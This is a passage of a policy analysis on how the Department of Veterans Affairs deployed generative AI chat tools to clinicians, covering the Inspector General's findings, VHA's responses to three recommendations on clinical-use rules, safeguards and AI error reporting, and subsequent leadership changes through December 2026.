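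An independent safety office was also important because the Chief AI Officer had two roles that could conflict. Vought told each agency to appoint such an officer to "champion their agency's AI goals". In an email about M-25-21, Worthington summarised the job as managing the inventory, categorising AI uses, setting strategy and encouraging adoption. The team that promoted VA GPT was therefore also responsible for categorising its risks. The team's knowledge of the tool was useful for this, but people who are trying to spread a tool may be too optimistic about it. The center had less reason to be too optimistic and could have challenged the description of VA GPT as an administrative tool.

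### The instruction to reduce barriers

VA leaders told the VA Office of Inspector General that they had prioritised rapid access to the chat tools over safeguards they considered impractical. One AI leader said the guidance was to minimise unnecessary bureaucratic oversight and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level".

The OIG accepted that this view fit part of M-25-21. Vought had told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements that inhibit innovation and responsible adoption". He had also told them to let agency heads delegate the acceptance of risk to "appropriate officials", so that they could act swiftly "with sufficient guardrails in place". VA could reasonably conclude that the department's top leaders did not have to make every decision about AI.

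But an official who accepts a risk for the agency has a different job from a physician who proofreads a note. A physician cannot monitor other hospitals, change VA GPT or test prompts between patients, so the lowest reasonable level for those tasks is probably a national office. Managing risks at the lowest reasonable level is a sensible principle, but VA's leaders seem to have applied it to risks that individual clinicians could not manage.

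The OIG objected that the leader's view overlooked how staff used the tools in patient care, and so led to too little risk management under the same memorandum. The OIG relied on Vought's instruction to manage risk in proportion, but that instruction supports the objection less than the OIG suggested. Vought introduced it as a way "to reduce redundancy and unnecessary burden", so he was warning against excessive safeguards as well as inadequate ones.

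Two other passages in the memorandum support the OIG better. Vought told agencies to ensure that rapid innovation is not "achieved at the expense of the American people" when AI plays a part in consequential government decisions. He also required them to set clear expectations for staff on appropriate use of AI, particularly for such decisions. VHA's guidance on using VA GPT in clinical settings was still a draft when the OIG published its warning, nine months after M-25-21.

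VA also had a reasonable case for moving quickly. Its acting chief AI officer, Kimberly McManus, made the point that not deploying technology carries its own risk. For example, delay could have encouraged some staff to paste patient information into public chatbots, which VA forbids. An approved tool is safer for patients' privacy, even if its summaries are no more accurate.

This argument is strongest against slow safeguards, such as requiring VA to test every prompt before anyone can use it. It is much weaker against safeguards that would not have delayed the tools by much, such as inviting the patient safety center to a meeting or giving clinicians an address for reporting errors. The OIG did not report which safeguards VA's leaders considered impractical, so it is hard to judge how reasonable those leaders were.

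McManus also told her conference audience that VA takes care to have "the right people at the table from the beginning", GovCIO Media reported. According to the OIG, this did not happen with the chat tools. But McManus was describing VA's general approach, and may have had later projects in mind.

M-25-21 was not the only cause of VA's hurry, because VA was already expanding its VA GPT pilot when Vought issued the memorandum in April 2025. The next day Worthington, VA's most senior AI official, told colleagues that its overall message was to "keep doing what we're doing, but go faster". Later that month he said it meant being aggressive about AI's opportunities while adding "common sense safeguards" in VA's most sensitive areas, such as health care. He therefore understood, almost six months before the OIG opened its review, that the policy called for safeguards in health care as well as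 speed.

The OIG criticized VA's leaders, but FedScoop's headline, *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*, suggests that clinicians were at fault.

### VA's own warnings and plans

VA had recognised the risk long before most of its staff had a chat tool. The July 2023 bulletin about "unknown consequences" came from the National AI Institute and the Office of the Chief Technology Officer, whose teams later supported clinical use of the chat tools.

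The VA Office of Inspector General also credited the bulletin with a recommendation to offer "clear guidance and guardrails", but its footnote for those words cites a May 2023 position paper by McManus and Varoon Mathur, in the chief technology officer's office. McManus thus advocated safeguards early on, and her later remarks about the risk of not deploying AI are only part of her position.

The OIG noted that the recommendation was not specific to health care. A general warning about a new technology is easy to write and does not show that anyone foresaw a summary with a missing allergy. But VA had more than two years between the bulletin and September 2025, when all its employees had access to a chat tool, so it can hardly argue that it had no reason to prepare for errors.

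In its October 2025 strategy, the Department of Veterans Affairs called its governance of AI "nascent but growing" and wrote that it was only beginning to assess how effectively staff used AI. It planned to set up AI governance in each of VHA's regional networks to manage high-impact health care AI and "ensure clinical safety and accountability".

Because VA had not classed the chat tools as high-impact, the regional bodies might have had no duty under this plan to oversee them, even in hospitals where clinicians used them every day. The strategy also does not mention the National Center for Patient Safety. It describes the two AI teams as a central "hub" and experts elsewhere in VA as "spokes", but that model was meant to spread expertise and train staff.

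The strategy was generally to let staff experiment early and use the lessons to set standards later. This is reasonable because the technology changes so quickly that rules written in advance may be obsolete within months. But VA can learn from an experiment only if it records the failures, and with the chat tools it measured the benefits but not the clinical errors.

### What Congress heard in September 2025

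Congress discussed these weaknesses a month before the OIG opened its review. On 15 September 2025 Carol Harris, a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, testified to a House subcommittee. In her written statement, *Key AI Practices Could Help Address Challenges* (Harris, 2025), she wrote that VA had reported 40 AI uses in 2023 and 229 in 2024, and that the number involving generative AI rose from one to 27.

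In December 2023, the GAO recommended that VA correct its inventory of AI uses, which contained errors and lacked some required information. VA had not done so when Harris testified. She warned that without an accurate inventory, VA could base its oversight of AI on "faulty data". This was serious because VA uses the inventory to record which AI needs safeguards. Another 26 GAO recommendations on VA's IT management were outstanding.

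Harris recommended a GAO framework for responsible AI that covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. VHA lacked monitoring for clinical use of the chat tools. VA had told the GAO that it had guidelines on the appropriate use of AI and trained staff to protect and handle federal information. That training covers privacy but not the accuracy of clinical text.

Worthington told the subcommittee that VA would "aggressively deploy" AI while keeping "strong controls" on security, privacy and effectiveness, according to the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs transcript. He said VA thoroughly reviewed each AI use to make sure it met the government's standards. VA can miss clinical risks in such a review if it lists the tool as administrative.

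Nikki Budzinski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was not convinced that VA was ready. She listed "the lack of regulation and governance structures" among her concerns and warned that VA was leaving AI projects "to happen in silos". She pointed out that the Office of Information and Technology, which houses the Chief AI Officer team, planned to cut at least 20% of its workforce. Tom Barrett, the Republican chairman, was more positive and credited VA with one of the government's first frameworks for reviewing AI, but he also warned that mistakes could harm veterans if nobody monitored the systems carefully. Nihill reported that lawmakers pressed Worthington on data privacy and the readiness of VA's workforce.

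VA and Congress therefore knew by September 2025 that VA's oversight of AI was immature, but that does not prove they knew about the specific gap the OIG later found. Most of the difficulties VA officials had described to the GAO were obstacles to using AI, such as slow purchasing, limited budgets and a shortage of experts, and Harris did not discuss how clinicians would report a chat tool's mistakes. The clearest sign that anyone at VA had seen the gap is the patient safety center's 2025 request to add AI to the error-reporting system. The OIG did not report whether the AI teams knew about the request.

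## What VA agreed to do and what has happened since

VA began bringing together its AI teams and patient safety experts in January 2026. That month the VHA IT Committee announced an AI in Healthcare Workgroup, which the National AI Institute and VA's Chief AI Office co-chair. After the OIG published its January memorandum, VA's AI leaders gave the National Center for Patient Safety a seat on the AI Assessment Subcommittee, another body under the IT Committee.

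The VA Office of Inspector General said its memorandum led to the safety center's seat. It did not link the workgroup to the memorandum, and VA may have planned the workgroup before the warning came out.

### What VA had done by June 2026

VA made the organisational changes first, and most of the changes that clinicians would notice were still plans when the June report came out:

| Step | Position in June 2026 |
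|---|---|
| AI in Healthcare Workgroup | Announced in January |
| Patient safety seat on the AI Assessment Subcommittee | Done |
| Safety information to accompany new AI tools | Written, and added to support materials for tools not yet released |
| AI category in the error-reporting system | In contact with the Defense Health Agency, with the category planned for a forthcoming update |
| Standard definition of an AI patient safety error | Planned |
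| Staff education on recognising and reporting AI errors | Planned |
| Recognising AI as a contributing factor in root cause analyses | Need identified, no method reported |

VA could fill a committee seat on its own, but it needed the Defense Health Agency to add the new category to the shared reporting system. The OIG wrote in its summary that VA had "engaged" with the agency, and elsewhere that the center "will coordinate" with it, but gave no date for the change.

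How useful that category is could depend on the definition of an AI error. VA holds clinicians responsible for checking AI text, so a patient safety manager could treat an allergy missing from an AI summary as the physician's mistake. If the definition excludes errors that a physician should have caught, almost nothing in a signed note will count as an AI error.

The OIG had little time to see how VHA responded to the warning. Kroviak (2026), who signed the January memorandum, promised that the OIG would assess in its final report whether VHA's response was adequate. But the inspectors stopped collecting evidence on 4 February, 20 days after they published the memorandum. Some later progress, such as the safety information for new tools, appears only in the comments VHA sent in May. In June, the OIG described VA's first steps but did not explicitly judge whether they were adequate. It presumably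 would not have made three recommendations if it had thought they were.

### Recommendation 1: rules for clinical use

The OIG addressed all three recommendations to the Under Secretary for Health. John Bartrum, who held the post at the time, replied with a target date of April 2027 for each, about 15 months after the public warning. VHA set no earlier deadlines and did not offer to restrict clinical use of the chat tools in the meantime.

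In its first recommendation, the OIG asked the Under Secretary to review how VHA currently uses the tools and to define which clinical uses are permissible, who oversees them, and how to reduce the risks. The OIG also asked for an outline of a plan for carrying this out.

Bartrum agreed to this only "in principle" and gave no reason. Agencies often use the phrase when they accept the aim of a recommendation but want some freedom in how they meet it. FedScoop left out the qualification and reported that VA had concurred.

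VHA's plan covers most of what the OIG asked for. The workgroup is to write guidance with the AI Assessment Subcommittee and AI leaders from VHA's regional networks. It will set requirements for using general-purpose AI in clinical work, and technical and procedural controls to enforce them. For specified uses, VHA also promised:

- performance tests and impact assessments before deployment
- continued monitoring
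- training for the particular use
- "transparency mechanisms", which VHA did not define

U.S. Medicine reported that VA's spokespersons responded to the January memorandum by pointing to clinicians' proofreading. But VHA now accepts that the organisation has to do some of the checking.

However, VHA did not promise to review current use, which was the OIG's first request. It may have thought the review was implied, or too difficult because VA cannot measure how widely clinicians use the tools. Without a review, the workgroup could write careful rules for visit notes and overlook a riskier practice that is just as common. Even a short anonymous survey of clinicians would help.

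The guidance will also include penalties for inappropriate use, which the OIG had not requested. VHA did not define "inappropriate". A penalty for pasting patient records into a forbidden public chatbot would be easy to defend. But if VHA also punished clinicians for signing notes with AI errors, a physician who noticed her own mistake a week later would have a reason to correct it without reporting it. The patient safety center would then lose the kind of report it is trying to encourage. VHA could reduce this problem by exempting honest mistakes that staff report themselves.

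### Recommendation 2: the safeguards for high-impact AI

The OIG's second recommendation is weaker than some accounts of it. The OIG asked the Under Secretary only to evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should be adapted for the chat tools. The summary of the June report refers to "requiring safeguards", the OIG's website summarised the recommendation as concerning "implementation of AI safeguards", and FedScoop reported that the OIG had recommended that VA require them.

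VHA agreed to the numbered recommendation, and the OIG lists that version when it tracks progress. VHA could therefore comply without classifying the chat tools as high-impact or adopting all seven federal minimum practices. For example, it could test the tools on a sample of records, conclude that summaries need extra safeguards but visit notes do not, and publish its reasons. It could even conclude that no new safeguards are needed, though it would need good evidence to persuade the OIG that it had done a real evaluation.

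VHA promised more than this. It skipped the question of whether to adapt the safeguards and committed to guidance "to ensure" that general-purpose AI tools undergo "appropriate" quality checks when clinicians use them. The checks include four of the seven minimum practices: testing, impact assessment, monitoring and training. VHA did not mention the other three, which are human oversight with a fail-safe, a way to appeal, and feedback from users and the public. It also promised to update its list of these tools as staff receive new ones.

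VHA did not promise to change the tools' classification. The classification matters because an agency must stop a high-impact use that lacks the required safeguards, unless it has a waiver, whereas VHA can relax its own guidance at any time. The word "appropriate" also lets VHA decide how much testing is enough. Still, well-enforced guidance would protect patients better than a high-impact label followed by superficial tests.

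The two teams that promoted the chat tools co-chair the workgroup, so they may set low standards for the tools. The patient safety center has formal input through the AI Assessment Subcommittee, but VHA mentioned that subcommittee only in its answers to the first and third recommendations. If the center does not help design the tests, VHA may repeat the mistake it made when it introduced the tools.

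### Recommendation 3: reporting AI errors

The third recommendation was to monitor AI risks through VHA's existing patient safety programs and to train staff to identify and report AI-related events. VHA had made its most visible progress on this recommendation. The center had written safety information for the launch of new AI tools and was leading the update of the reporting system.

VHA's answer is less convincing on training. It described educational resources for "incorporating patient safety processes into AI governance activities", which sound meant for people who manage AI rather than for nurses and physicians. The center had separately planned an education campaign on recognising and reporting AI errors, but VHA did not mention the campaign in its answer or estimate how many staff it would train. The new safety information is for "upcoming" products, so a physician who has used VA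 GPT for a year may never see it.

None of the recommendations requires VHA to label AI-drafted text in medical records. The transparency mechanisms that VHA promised might include labels, but VHA has not committed to them. VHA could carry out all three recommendations and still be unable to find the notes written with help from its chat tools.

### How the OIG closes a recommendation

The OIG lists each recommendation on its website as "Open", "Closed-Implemented" or "Closed-Not Implemented", so VA has not necessarily carried out a closed recommendation.

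The OIG wrote that it would follow up on VHA's planned and recent actions to make sure they "have been effective and sustained". This is a higher standard than publishing a policy. For the third recommendation, VHA might have to show that staff can recognise AI errors and that some still report them months after training. The OIG did not specify what evidence it would accept.

VHA's formal commitments all come from the June report, because the VA Office of Inspector General made no recommendations in January.

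### Changes of officials

Two of the most senior officials responsible for the chat tools left VA within four months of each other. Charles Worthington announced on 12 March 2026 that he was stepping down as chief technology officer and chief AI officer. He wrote that "the time is right", according to MeriTalk, and did not say where he was going. VA divided his work between George Waddington, who became acting chief technology officer on 16 March, and Kimberly McManus, who became acting chief AI officer. McManus co-wrote the 2023 position paper that called for guardrails on generative AI.

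Worthington said his team had increased access to generative AI from less than 1% of VA employees to all of them in one year. He had also helped provide clinical decision support tools to 110,000 clinicians and AI scribes to more than 2,500. By comparison, VHA gave itself 15 months from the OIG's warning to write rules for using the chat tools in clinical care.

Bartrum left next. He told staff on 30 June, less than three weeks after the OIG published his response, that he was resigning to focus on his family and his health, and that he would support the administration from the private sector. His resignation took effect on 6 July. FedScoop's *VA health secretary quits less than a year into tenure* mentions the June report, but there is no evidence that the report was connected to his departure.

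Reports in the following week named two different successors. On 7 July, VA officials said that Lee Payne, the deputy under secretary for health, would be acting under secretary, according to *VA’s top health administrator departs post, temporary replacement named* (Kime, 2026). *VA Names Lee Payne Acting Under Secretary for Health* (Edwards, 2026) repeated this a day later, citing the earlier report. But on 10 July, FedScoop's *VA taps familiar face as acting health secretary overseeing EHR work* cited an internal email that identified John Figueroa as VHA's acting head.

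Figueroa became acting under secretary for health. Smith (2026), in *John Figueroa Named VA Acting Under Secretary for Health*, wrote on 13 July that his appointment superseded the reports about Payne. It is unclear whether Payne filled in for a few days or VA changed its plan before he started. Figueroa is the latest person known to have held the post, but it is not established whether he still held it in December 2026 or whether McManus was still acting chief AI officer then.

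Figueroa, a former health care executive, had also been acting under secretary from November 2025 until Bartrum arrived in January, so he led VHA while the OIG did most of its work for the January memorandum. In his July email he listed "continuing to adopt technologies, such as AI Scribe" among his priorities. In the passages FedScoop quoted, he did not mention the chat tools or the OIG's recommendations.

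The recommendations are addressed to the office of the Under Secretary, so Bartrum's successors inherited his promises. But new leaders may give them less attention, and VHA has also been reorganising. In early December, Kime reported in *VA healthcare reorganization complete, being ‘fine-tuned,’ Secretary Collins says* (2026) that the framework for the restructuring was in place and that VA was carrying it out. VHA's plan for the chat tools depends on several committees and on AI leaders in the regional networks. If the restructuring moves or merges these, VHA will have to reassign their unfinished work.

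### The position in December 2026

On 9 July 2026, four weeks after publishing the June report, the OIG listed all three recommendations as open on its website. Their status in December is not established. They may well still have been open then without VHA being behind schedule, since its target was April 2027.

It is also unclear whether VHA had issued the guidance on clinical use by December, or whether staff could yet select an AI category when reporting an error.

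VA changed the tools without waiting for the guidance. Copilot Chat had web search by June, but the OIG did not report whether VA had tested the new feature for clinical questions. In May, VHA mentioned "upcoming generative AI product releases" without naming them, and in September Robles reported that VA was expanding Ambient AI Scribe. It is unclear which other generative AI tools clinicians had received by December. The "AI-friendly" changes VA announced in November were to its public website (Will, 2026, *VA website gets a redesign with more AI-friendly updates coming*).

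The OIG sent the June report to six congressional committees and subcommittees, including the veterans' affairs committees of both houses, so Congress had the information it needed to press VA on the chat tools. The OIG also sent a copy to OMB, which wrote the rule on high-impact AI.

No congressional hearing or public statement on the OIG's chat tool findings was known as of December, and it is unclear whether any bill addresses them. The closest public sign of interest came in July, when Nikki Budzinski said that some VA employees had reported incorrect information from technologies that process benefit claims, according to Robles (2026) in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*. A mistake in a claim can cost a veteran money. Budzinski's concern about false output is similar to the OIG's, but VHA's plan for clinical chat tools would not address it.
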